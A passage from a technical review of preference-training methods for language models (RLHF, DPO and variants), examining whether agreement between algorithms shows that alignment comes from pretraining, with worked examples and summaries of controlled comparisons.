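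In practice, the penalty may also matter less than the theory suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which adopts the same Bayesian reading, notes that training with an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as training without one and stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen level. If so, algorithms with and without a penalty could produce similar models because both runs were short.

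### How much evidence agreement provides

Bayes' rule also applies to the choice between explanations, which is a separate calculation from the policy's own update. The strength of agreement as evidence is the likelihood ratio

P(agreement | the starting model supplied the behavior) / P(agreement | the preferences supplied the behavior)

The new odds between the two explanations are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If all four premises hold, the algorithms would almost certainly agree under either explanation, so both probabilities and their ratio are close to 1. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing the agreement should still think them about equally likely afterward.

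The ratio can rise above 1 if training stops short of the optimum, because covering the same fraction of the distance leaves a larger gap when the policy starts farther away. Suppose three algorithms cover 80%, 90% and 100% of the distance from start to optimum, measured in log odds. From a 90% start, they produce 94.2%, 94.6% and 95.0% good responses. From a 5% start, they produce 85.4%, 91.3% and 95.0%. Close agreement would then favor the 90% start. If, for illustration, agreement within one point had a 90% chance from the higher start and a 30% chance from the lower one, the ratio would be 3, and even odds would become three to one in favor of the starting model.

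Algorithms with different optima could also give similar results. With one-token responses, no margin and the same β, SimPO's optimum has 68% good responses under the preferences from the 90% start and 99.7% under those from the 5% start, while DPO's has 95% in both cases. If the two algorithms nevertheless gave the same result, it may be because neither had moved far from an already good starting model, or because the measurement was too coarse to separate them. A coarse measurement moves the ratio back toward 1, because the algorithms would then seem to agree whichever explanation was true.

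Agreement can therefore support the pretraining explanation only to the extent that a premise fails in a way that would have made the algorithms disagree if alignment had come mostly from the preferences.

### Related inferences in reinforcement learning

If different preference algorithms give similar results, one might infer that alignment comes from pretraining. This is best treated as a possible argument, not as a position anyone has stated. Some similar arguments appear in reinforcement learning research, though most of them rest on more than agreement between algorithms.

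In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns from pretraining. They pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical data, including sets of solutions in recognizable formats, then rewarded correct answers to school mathematics problems. Under both PPO and GRPO, the models came to write in the format of a single pretraining dataset. Expert Iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, changed the format only slightly.

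The study's best evidence about the source of alignment comes from changing the pretraining data. A model pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of another dataset, OpenMathInstruct1, settled on TinyGSM's format under PPO. With eight copies, the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format and was less accurate. The algorithm and the reward were the same in both runs, so the difference must have come from pretraining, which agreement between PPO and GRPO alone could not have shown.

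*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to arguing from agreement. It proposes that if the same small set of weights changes across random seeds, datasets and algorithms, this would suggest a structure of the pretrained model rather than an artifact of one training setup. The overlap was well above chance. One test changed the seed, data and algorithm together, which makes a shared reward a less likely explanation than when every algorithm trains on the same preferences. But overlap in which weights change doesn't establish where a model's honesty or considerateness came from.

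*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) instead compares trained models with their own base models. It finds that, with the training methods of the time, the models' reasoning abilities stayed within the limits of their base models. The paper's models were trained on checkable answers, not preferences, but comparison with the base model is also the informative one in the two-response example.

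### The starting model is part of the objective

The starting model still matters when algorithms share an objective, because π_ref is a factor in π*. Even from the 5% start, where the preferences account for most of the final rate of good responses, the result depends on the reference policy already producing a good response one time in twenty. If it had produced one once in 100,000 times, the same preferences would have raised the rate only to 0.36%.

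Pretraining can make the good response available without making it common. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) supports the claim about availability, since it describes offline preference optimization as mostly reweighting behavior that the model can already produce. That description is compatible with either starting point in the example. The pretraining explanation, however, is that the algorithms had little left to change, which requires the good response to have been common already.

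Because the algorithms share an objective, their agreement is therefore not evidence that pretraining determined the behavior. Pretraining may well have determined it, but other evidence is needed to show that.

The starting model and the reward are also less separate in practice than in the formula. Swamy and colleagues note that developers often train the reward model from the same checkpoint as the policy. How the reward model scores responses unlike any in the preference data may then reflect what that checkpoint had already learned. Pretraining can therefore have some of its influence through r, even though the formula attributes that influence to the preferences.

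A reference policy's good behavior may not come from pretraining either, because the reference is usually an SFT model. Suppose the reference that starts at 90% is an SFT model. Its base model might have given the good response 85% of the time, or only 5%. The table splits the logarithm of the final odds into contributions from pretraining, SFT and preference training.

| | Base model at 85% | Base model at 5% |
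|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.7 | −2.9 |
| Change in SFT | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| Change in preference training | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Final log-odds (95% good responses) | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Comparing the final model with its reference would show in both columns that preference training changed little. Only a comparison with the base model shows whether the alignment came from pretraining or SFT.

Mitchell and colleagues base a method on a two-part version of this split. They subtract a small base model's log-probabilities from those of its fine-tuned version and add the difference to the log-probabilities of a larger base model. For instance, they add the difference between the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat and base models to the 70-billion-parameter base model. In their illustration, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model responds with a place, but the wrong one. The large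 base model has learned the right place but may continue with a year instead. Combining them gives the right place.

*Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) describes the same idea as applying one model's implicit reward to a different pretrained model, possibly with another architecture. But when a chat model has gone through both SFT and preference training, its difference from the base model combines the effects of both stages, and separating them also requires the SFT checkpoint.

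### Three kinds of agreement

Similar results can mean that the algorithms reached the same new policy, that none of them moved away from the starting policy, or that the measurement failed to detect their differences. When preferences call for a large change, the shared-objective explanation predicts only the first.

In a summarization experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, eight preference algorithms gave similar results after improving substantially on the starting model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to summarize Reddit posts, and a GPT-4 model compared its summaries with reference summaries. The starting SFT model won 35.6% of the comparisons, and the preference-trained models won between 87.2% and 92.6%. Because preference training more than doubled the win rate, the starting model's behavior can't account for those scores by itself.

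It is less clear whether the eight algorithms reached the same policy. They include SimPO and ORPO, which don't share DPO's optimum, and a win rate above 90% leaves little room for differences to appear. Gorbatovski and colleagues offer another explanation, that algorithms score alike when a task is very easy or very hard for the model and differ when it is of intermediate difficulty. They also plot quality against KL divergence from the reference, which helps show how far a policy has moved. But policies with equal divergence can still differ. If the reference gives three responses equal probability, for example, the divergence is the same whichever response is raised to 80%, with the other two at 10% each.

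Algorithms can also agree on a behavior because none of them changed it much from the starting model. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with six algorithms, including SFT, DPO and a version of GRPO. On three general tests of reasoning and common sense, the starting model averaged 59.30% and the trained models between 59.01% and 59.48%. On the mathematics problems, the starting model scored 31.2% and the trained models between 38.7% and 58.0%. Their agreement on the general tests is therefore weak evidence about the algorithms, because the training barely affected what those tests measure. Pretraining alone can't explain that agreement either, because Li started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

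A coarse measure can also make different policies look alike. In the same experiments, SFT and DPO both scored 33.97% on the mathematics problems with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, but SFT led by 5 points with 1.5 billion parameters and DPO led by 7 with 7 billion. The tie on the smallest model shows only that SFT and DPO solved the same number of problems. They may have solved different problems or written different solutions.

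Strict formatting rules in a test can also create or remove a difference between models. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and SFT 76.4% when answers had to appear in the required format. With a more flexible scorer that also accepts other formats, SimPO's score fell by 4.9 points and SFT's rose by 3.9, narrowing the gap from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

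## When real training misses the shared optimum

The argument that agreement between algorithms is uninformative assumes that training brings every policy close to π*. Real training can fall short because nobody compared some of the responses, because there are too few labels, or because the model can't represent the right reward or policy. Some of these problems affect RLHF and DPO equally, while others make their results differ. In one controlled experiment, online and offline training ended 10 to 12 percentage points apart in win rate despite using the same starting model and preference data.

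### Responses that nobody compared

If people never compare response 3 in the running example, DPO's loss is the same for the policies (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) and (0.04, 0.06, 0.90). A KL penalty computed on the model's own samples is much larger for the second policy, whose divergence from the reference is 1.77 nats, compared with 0.30 for the first. A model with the second policy writes response 3 nine times out of ten and incurs a large penalty each time.

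However, the penalty isn't enough to determine π*. Of the policies with the right odds between responses 1 and 2, the one with the lowest divergence gives response 3 about 11% of the time, close to the reference's 10%. People like response 3 best, but no comparison shows this, so the penalty only keeps the policy near the reference.

In RLHF, the reward model also has to score response 3 without any data on it. If it scores responses 1 and 2 at 0 and 1, and the developer limits all scores to between 0 and 2, the optimum at β = 1 produces response 3 between 7% and 34% of the time. To reach 90%, response 3 would need a score of about 4.8. RLHF can be wrong about a response that nobody compared, but limiting the scores limits how large the error can be.

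Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved that every policy RLHF can produce from a dataset also minimizes DPO's loss, but that RLHF can't produce some of the policies that minimize DPO's loss. In their counterexample, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the second response has zero probability, so (0.1, 0, 0.9) is as good as (1, 0, 0). RLHF can only produce (1, 0, 0), because its optimum gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference. They also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23, while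 PPO kept such responses rare.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) works out how much coverage each algorithm needs. DPO needs global coverage, which means that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference does. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C times its typical error in fitting the scores. Without it, there is no guarantee. For example, if the policy's implicit scores for two covered responses are both too low by 0.01, then at β = 0.1 almost 10% of the probability is left over. The policy can put all of it on a response that the reference never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite.

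C is finite because a language model gives every response a nonzero probability, but it is too large for a guarantee proportional to it to be useful. With 10^250 possible fifty-token responses, at least one has a reference probability of 10^−250 or less. A policy that always gave that response would make it at least 10^250 times as likely as it is under the reference model.

RLHF needs the reference to cover only policies within a certain divergence of it. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy's divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, or 20 nats when R is 1 and β is 0.1. This limit depends on bounded scores, which Song and colleagues consider realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. They acknowledge that a policy within the limit can still make some responses exponentially more likely than the reference does. RLHF's guarantee can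 therefore be weak, although it is never worse than DPO's.

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a KL penalty on the model's own samples to the DPO loss. The samples need no labels. They tested it by training Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries:

| Model size | Algorithm | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
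|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO and still won more often, so at least some of DPO's movement away from the reference did not improve its summaries. But HyPO's win rate remained below PPO's in comparable experiments, so weak control of the divergence probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

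### One-sided labels

A dataset can cover every response and still have too few labels for each pair. If people choose the better response 73% of the time, three labels for the same pair will all agree 41% of the time, and ten will all agree 4% of the time. When all the labels for a pair agree, DPO's loss has no finite minimum, so β no longer determines where training ends up. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic test by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

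RLHF's reward model is trained with the same loss and so has the same problem, but a developer can limit it in RLHF's second step by clipping the reward. If clipping keeps the score gap between two responses to at most 3, the RLHF optimum at β = 1 multiplies the odds between them by no more than about 20, however one-sided the labels were. Standard DPO has no separate reward to clip, so it depends on training ending early enough.

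Large datasets offer some protection because one network fits all the pairs, so opposite labels on similar prompts act somewhat like repeated comparisons of the same pair. This protection probably weakens with repeated passes over the data, as the network starts to fit individual labels. When Song and colleagues trained for five passes instead of one, DPO drifted further from the reference than HyPO did. Two runs with the same nominal optimum can therefore give different models if one trains for longer.

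### Whether the equivalence depends on the reference

One-sided labels also explain why Yang and colleagues conclude that RLHF and DPO are equivalent only when the reference policy is good enough. In the earlier three-response example, RLHF and DPO share an optimum that favors the worse response, which violates Yang and colleagues' condition.

The optimum that both algorithms share can still favor the worse of two responses if the reference model strongly favors it. If the reference's log-margin, the log of the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's, is −3, the worse response is about 20 times as likely as the better one. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.5, the log-margin at the optimum is −3 + 1/0.5 = −1, so the worse response is still about 2.7 times as likely.

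Yang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection in their appendices. They agree that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of the margin, but argue that DPO's loss always falls as the margin rises, so its optimum is at infinity while RLHF's stays at −1.

But the loss keeps falling as the margin grows only if every label favors the same response. If 73% of labels favor the better response and 27% the worse one, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 1, the average loss is 0.582 at a margin of −1 and rises to 0.586 at −0.6. With unanimous labels, DPO's optimum does lie at infinity, but the reward model's scores would also grow without limit. The calculation fails because the labels are unanimous, regardless of the quality of the reference. DPO's optimum would also lie at infinity for a reference margin of +3, which satisfies the condition.

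Yang and colleagues also argue that RLHF's failures are easier to diagnose and correct, for instance by changing β, while DPO's loss curve doesn't reveal the problem. They are right that a developer can't tell from a low DPO loss which response the model now favors. But changing β also works for DPO, since halving it to 0.25 moves both optima from −1 to +1.

A poor reference can still slow DPO down. The weight on each update is 0.5 at the start of training, and in this example it would fall to 0.18 when the margin reached zero, so a short run may end with the worse response still more likely. Yang and colleagues trained models from deliberately misaligned references and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. After adjustment for answer length, DPO won 15.5% to 17.2% of comparisons, while their own algorithm, which adds a constraint in favor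 of the preferred response, won 24.3% to 27.6%. This is good evidence that a bad reference hurts DPO, but not that RLHF would have done better, because the test compared DPO only with an algorithm designed to have a different optimum.

### Models that can't represent the optimum

The derivation of DPO assumes the policy can be any probability distribution, but a real model has limited parameters and can represent only some distributions. A real reward model can likewise represent only some reward functions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effects of these limits, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. It scores each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty, the objective that RLHF and DPO are supposed to share.

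| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent π*? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy available; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches π*; RLHF can do worse |
| No | No | Equal if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

When only the policy is limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then searches for the best policy the model can represent. DPO searches for the policy whose implicit scores best fit the comparisons, which may be a different one. Sampling new responses during training doesn't necessarily help. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO still does worse than RLHF, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring the two closer. When only the reward model is limited, RLHF optimizes the wrong reward, while DPO avoids this problem because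 it has no separate reward model.

When RLHF's reward model and DPO's policy can express the same limited set of rewards, the two methods make the same mistake and produce equally good policies. Online DPO can outperform both in some of these cases because it collects comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to generate.

Shi and colleagues checked these predictions with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), treating an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited. It did worse when only the reward model was limited, and also when both were, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model in the latter case. The results agree with the theory, but they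 don't show which row of the table describes an ordinary training run, because the limits were artificial.

The two models will probably differ in practice. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a policy of up to 175 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task even when the two models are the same size. The reward model only has to score finished responses, while the policy has to choose each token according to how good the continuations are likely to be, so its target depends on both the reward and everything the reference might write next.

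### How DPO can reverse a preference

Training can go badly wrong when only the policy is limited. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) describe DPO as a projection. Each policy the model can represent implies a set of scores, and DPO picks the policy whose scores best predict the observed choices. If some policy implies the true rewards, DPO finds it. If none does, DPO is what statisticians call misspecified, and the policy it picks depends on how often each pair appears in the data, since frequent pairs count for more.

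Their example has three responses, here called A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3. The trained policy has only one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so making A more likely always makes B less likely. The table shows the results at β = 1.

| Policy | A (reward 1) | B (reward 2) | C (reward 0) | Average reward |
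|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

In the last row, people mostly compare A with C and usually choose A. DPO raises A's probability to fit those choices, which lowers B's as a side effect, even though people like B best. The average reward ends up below that of the untrained reference. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't end up below the reference, because it can always stay there and moves away only if the gain in reward is at least as large as the KL penalty.

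More data or better optimization would not correct the reversal. The reference policy also covers all three responses well, with a coverage constant C of 3. Song and colleagues' guarantee for DPO doesn't apply because it assumes that the policy's scores fit the true rewards closely, and here they can't.

The reversal happens only when comparisons between A and C are more than about 3.6 times as common as those of each other pair, whatever the value of β. If researchers sampled both responses from this reference, all pairs would be equally common and DPO would move in the right direction, though less far than RLHF. In datasets that combine responses from several models, some pairs may be much more common than others, so DPO could move in the wrong direction.

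The example also gives RLHF an advantage by assuming that its reward model is perfect. A reward model with the same single adjustable number would learn the same wrong scores from the lopsided data. RLHF would then produce the same policy as DPO, (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), which is worse than the reference. A limited model therefore makes RLHF and DPO differ only if the reward model and the policy are limited in different ways.

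Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, gives each response in the data an extra adjustable score. A penalty confines these scores to patterns that would not change RLHF's solution for small policy changes. In the example, the rewards (1, 2, 0) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the extra scores absorb. The fit is now exact, so the frequency of each pair no longer matters. The resulting policy matches RLHF's when β is large. At β = 1, θ moves in the right direction but only about half as far as under RLHF.

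In one test presented at ICLR 2026, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The starting model scored 25.4%, compared with 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's large improvement doesn't establish that misspecification held DPO back. The extra scores AuxDPO adds for individual responses could also have helped by absorbing noise in the labels, and the comparison doesn't include RLHF, whose solution AuxDPO is meant to approach.

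### Why DPO may need more data

RLHF and DPO can also differ even when both models can represent the right answer, because one may need more comparisons to find it. Shi and colleagues prove this for an artificial task in which a model writes two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only k of d possible features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but DPO's policy can't because its target for the first token also includes the value of whatever is likely to follow, which can involve all d features.

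With n comparisons and d features, of which k matter, the reward model's squared error is at most on the order of √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least on the order of d/n. If d is 10,000 and k is 10, then ignoring constants, the bounds with 10,000 comparisons are about 0.1 for the reward model and 1 for DPO. With a million comparisons, both are about 0.01. Beyond that point DPO's bound is lower because it shrinks faster, so the theorem shows an advantage for RLHF only when data is limited, as it usually is in preference training.

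Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Large. They trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset and measured how well each predicted preferences. As the data shrank, the reward models did better than the DPO policies, even though every model fitted at least 85% of its training pairs.

### The same data, online and offline

Swamy and colleagues tested most directly whether training reaches the shared optimum. They proved that online and offline training should agree, then found that they didn't. Their theorem treats RLHF as two steps. The first finds the reward function that makes the observed preferences most likely, and the second finds the policy that best matches that reward. If each available reward function corresponds to exactly one available policy, and vice versa, the second step loses nothing, and fitting the policy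 directly to the preferences gives the same result. Under the theorem's other assumptions, this holds for any dataset, even one that is small or has poor coverage.

This is consistent with Song and colleagues' result. If a reward model and a policy can express exactly the same rewards, a response that nobody compared is equally undetermined for both. Song and colleagues find a difference between the algorithms because they limit the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit scores, which breaks the correspondence the theorem requires.

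Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce the theorem's conditions with Pythia models and the Reddit summarization task. The reward models started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policies, with one extra linear layer, and were trained on the same preference data. Both offline and online training used DPO with the same settings. For online training, the current policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and used GPT-4o as the judge.

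Starting from the SFT model, online training achieved a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO, and the gap stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the data. Both methods used the same number of training steps, and offline DPO had been tuned until it scored well above earlier published results. A further round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels. A shared objective and shared data were therefore not enough to make online and offline training perform equally well.

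The online runs departed from the theorem in two ways. First, the reward model always labeled its top-scoring summary as the winner, however small the difference in scores, whereas human labels reflect how close a comparison is. These sharper labels push the policy beyond π*. Second, the round that started from the DPO policy also used that policy as its reference. If both rounds fitted the same reward, their combined optimum would be π* with β halved. Part of the improvement may therefore come from aiming at a more strongly optimized policy rather than from getting closer to the original optimum.

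Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations for the gap. One is that a model learns more from its own samples, but the labels for those samples come from a reward model trained on the original preferences, so they can't add information about what people like. Another, which Song and colleagues argue for, is that offline DPO controls divergence from the reference policy poorly. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it is the whole cause, since adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap and SimPO performs well without a reference policy.

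A third possibility is that extra samples make optimization easier even if they add no information. Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the SFT data, which nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate. A fourth possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, they built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. An online round still improved the policy trained with offline DPO.

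On the narrower dataset, however, online training that started from the SFT model only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues expected this, since the reward model was just relabeling the same kind of summaries. But the original gap also disappeared once the offline pairs came from the policy being trained. Coverage may therefore matter more than they acknowledge, particularly since the run that still showed an improvement used the changed reference.

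The fifth explanation is that reward models generalize better to new responses. Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, and were better at picking the best of several new summaries. But this doesn't explain why reward models generalize better, since both kinds of model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs.

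Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A limited dataset may be enough to learn a simple reward function. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO has to search among all policies. Shi and colleagues' two-token task is a worked example of this. In the summarization experiments, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging is simpler.

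If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and an additional online round raised the win rate by about one point at most. They also tested a reward that measured word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge could compute only by knowing that summary. The online round brought no improvement in that case.

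The two-word result may also be explained by coverage, because a dataset can cover short responses far more easily than long ones. The word-overlap result is harder to explain this way. Its preference pairs came from the policy's own samples, as they did in the GPT-4o test where an online round helped, so the main difference was the reward. The word-overlap result is also evidence against the idea that sharper labels or a changed reference are enough to produce an improvement, since its online round had both and didn't help.

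If the favored explanation is right, online and offline training should also converge with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of convergence as they increased the data to the full training set. They conclude that offline DPO would need far more summarization comparisons than the dataset contains to catch up.

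## How similar the results are in controlled comparisons

When researchers start several preference algorithms from the same model, train them on the same pairs and tune them equally, most score within a few points of each other. But some gaps exceed ten points, and neither the similar scores nor the large gaps correspond to which algorithms share DPO's optimum.

### Eight offline algorithms with equal tuning

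Gorbatovski and colleagues ran one of the most careful comparisons of offline algorithms. Their eight algorithms differ in two respects. DPO, IPO, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO score a response by its log-ratio, which compares the policy with the reference, while SimPO, ORPO and ASFT use only the policy's own probability. The algorithms also differ in what the loss does with the scores. In DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which Gorbatovski and colleagues call pairwise, only the gap between the two responses' scores matters. The pointwise algorithms, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, push the preferred response's score up and the other's down separately, so adding ten points to both scores changes the loss. (The grouping is slightly rough, because Cal-DPO's loss also contains a pairwise term.)

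For the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 208,000 public conversations, then used each of the eight algorithms to train a copy of that SFT model on the same 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For each algorithm, they tried at least six values of β, usually with three or four learning rates, and reported the best run. They repeated this with Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

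All eight algorithms improved greatly on the SFT model at the easier task of summarizing Reddit posts, and seven of them finished with win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%. With 500 test posts, the standard error at these win rates is about 1.3 points, so the order of those seven is mostly due to chance.

The differences were clearer on harder tests. ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model to judge answers against those of a fixed baseline model. The mathematics column gives the average over six problem sets for Qwen 2.5 14B, which had separate SFT and preference training on mathematical data.

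| Algorithm | Reference policy in the loss | Type | ArenaHard, Llama 8B (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted, Llama 8B (%) | Mathematics, Qwen 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | – | 2.6 | 10.3 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Yes | Pairwise | 19.0 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Yes | Pairwise | 19.1 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | No | Pairwise | 21.5 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | No | Pairwise | 20.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
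| APO-Zero | Yes | Pointwise | 17.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Yes | Pointwise | 15.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Yes | Pointwise | 15.2 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | No | Pointwise | 13.5 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

Each trained model's ArenaHard score has a confidence interval of nearly ±2 points, too wide to distinguish DPO from SimPO. The two groups' averages differ by 4.85 points. To test that gap, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared it with the gaps from all 70 ways of dividing the eight algorithms into two groups of four. Only the actual division gives a gap of at least 4.85 points, so p is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value the test can produce.

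A p-value of 0.014 here means only that every pairwise algorithm scored above every pointwise one, regardless of the margin. This was true on all four measures used for the 8B model, although these are not independent confirmations because they measure the same eight models. For the 3B model it was true on only two measures, and the differences in average win rate were between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

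The groups also separated on Mistral 7B, but scores varied more among the pairwise algorithms. SimPO won 22.3% of ArenaHard comparisons and IPO won 15.9%, yet IPO had the best length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, which is scored without a judge, the groups' results overlapped for Qwen 2.5 7B but not for the 14B model.

Some prompts have high scores for both responses, and others have low scores for both. Gorbatovski and colleagues think pointwise algorithms waste some of a model's capacity on removing this difference between prompts, which doesn't affect a pairwise loss. To test this with tiny networks, they added 0.9 to both responses' scores for half of the prompts. Pairwise training did clearly better when the network had three hidden units, but not when it had one unit or more than four. Without the added 0.9, all the algorithms did equally well. The toy result supports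 their explanation, but they had no measure of difficulty on the real tasks that was independent of the results, so it is hard to predict which other tasks will show a gap between pairwise and pointwise algorithms.

### What tuning contributes

Some of the agreement exists only because Gorbatovski and colleagues modified and tuned the algorithms. In a separate experiment using only UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with ORPO in its original one-stage form. It scored 24.1% when trained with ORPO's preference term alone after a separate SFT stage, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. The SFT stage can't explain the improvement by itself, because training the same SFT model with the original loss, which has one more term, gave only 13.4%, more than ten points lower.

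Adding and tuning β mattered even more for ASFT, raising its win rate on summarization by 43.4 points, from about 44% to 87%. A comparison at default settings could easily have shown a large gap between ASFT and DPO.

The best settings also make it unlikely that the algorithms give similar results because they reached π*. DPO did best on Llama 3.1 8B with β at 0.003. At that value, a score gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e^333, and a response that is a billion times less likely than another under the reference becomes the more likely one under π* if its score is just 0.07 higher. In practice, π* would give the highest-scoring of all possible responses to each prompt. A model trained on 61,000 pairs is very unlikely to be close to this policy. The learning rate and the length of the run probably do more than the KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves.

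Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted AlpacaEval 2 scores against KL divergence from the reference. For the 8B model, the pairwise algorithms reached higher scores, though with overlapping confidence intervals. For summarization and for the 3B model on UltraFeedback, the plots showed no clear separation. A large β keeps DPO's divergence close to zero, but not that of the odds-based algorithms, ORPO and ASFT, because their losses contain nothing that keeps the policy close to the reference. Algorithms that use the log-ratio were less likely to deteriorate at poor settings, but their best scores were no higher, so the reference policy seems to have protected against bad tuning more than it determined the outcome.

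### Twenty versions of DPO on mathematics

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li held more fixed and tuned less. The study covers about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models. The offline runs used the same code, optimizer and learning rate. Their preference pairs came from a model's own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One part of the study compares DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs per method.

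DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. Because making 19 comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19. At the resulting threshold of 0.0026, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

This doesn't prove that the other 18 variants are equal to DPO. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, with a p-value of 0.013, and the reported averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval for its lead of roughly 1.3 to 6.9 points. DPO's scores varied so much between runs that the standard error of any difference from DPO is at least one point, so the design can't have had the 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference that Li estimates. For twelve of the twenty algorithms, all five runs also ended with exactly the same loss, because a bug gave runs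 the same data order whatever the random seed.

Li's estimate that the loss function changes scores by about one point also looks low. It appears to come from the narrow range among DPO, IPO and KTO, which was 0.7 points for the 0.5B model and 1.2 points for the 1.5B model. After Li fixed the bug and repeated the 1.5B runs, that range was 3.2 points. The range across all twenty algorithms was 15.7 points.

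SimPO's poor result is probably due to its settings. Li used a β of 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5, so the preferred response reaches the margin only if its tokens are, on average, about 148 times as probable as those of the other response. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO for mathematics on Qwen 2.5 7B, the best β was 20, and the tokens had to be about 2.2 times as probable. Their SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 83.0% for DPO, a much smaller gap than Li's.

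### Online training and larger models

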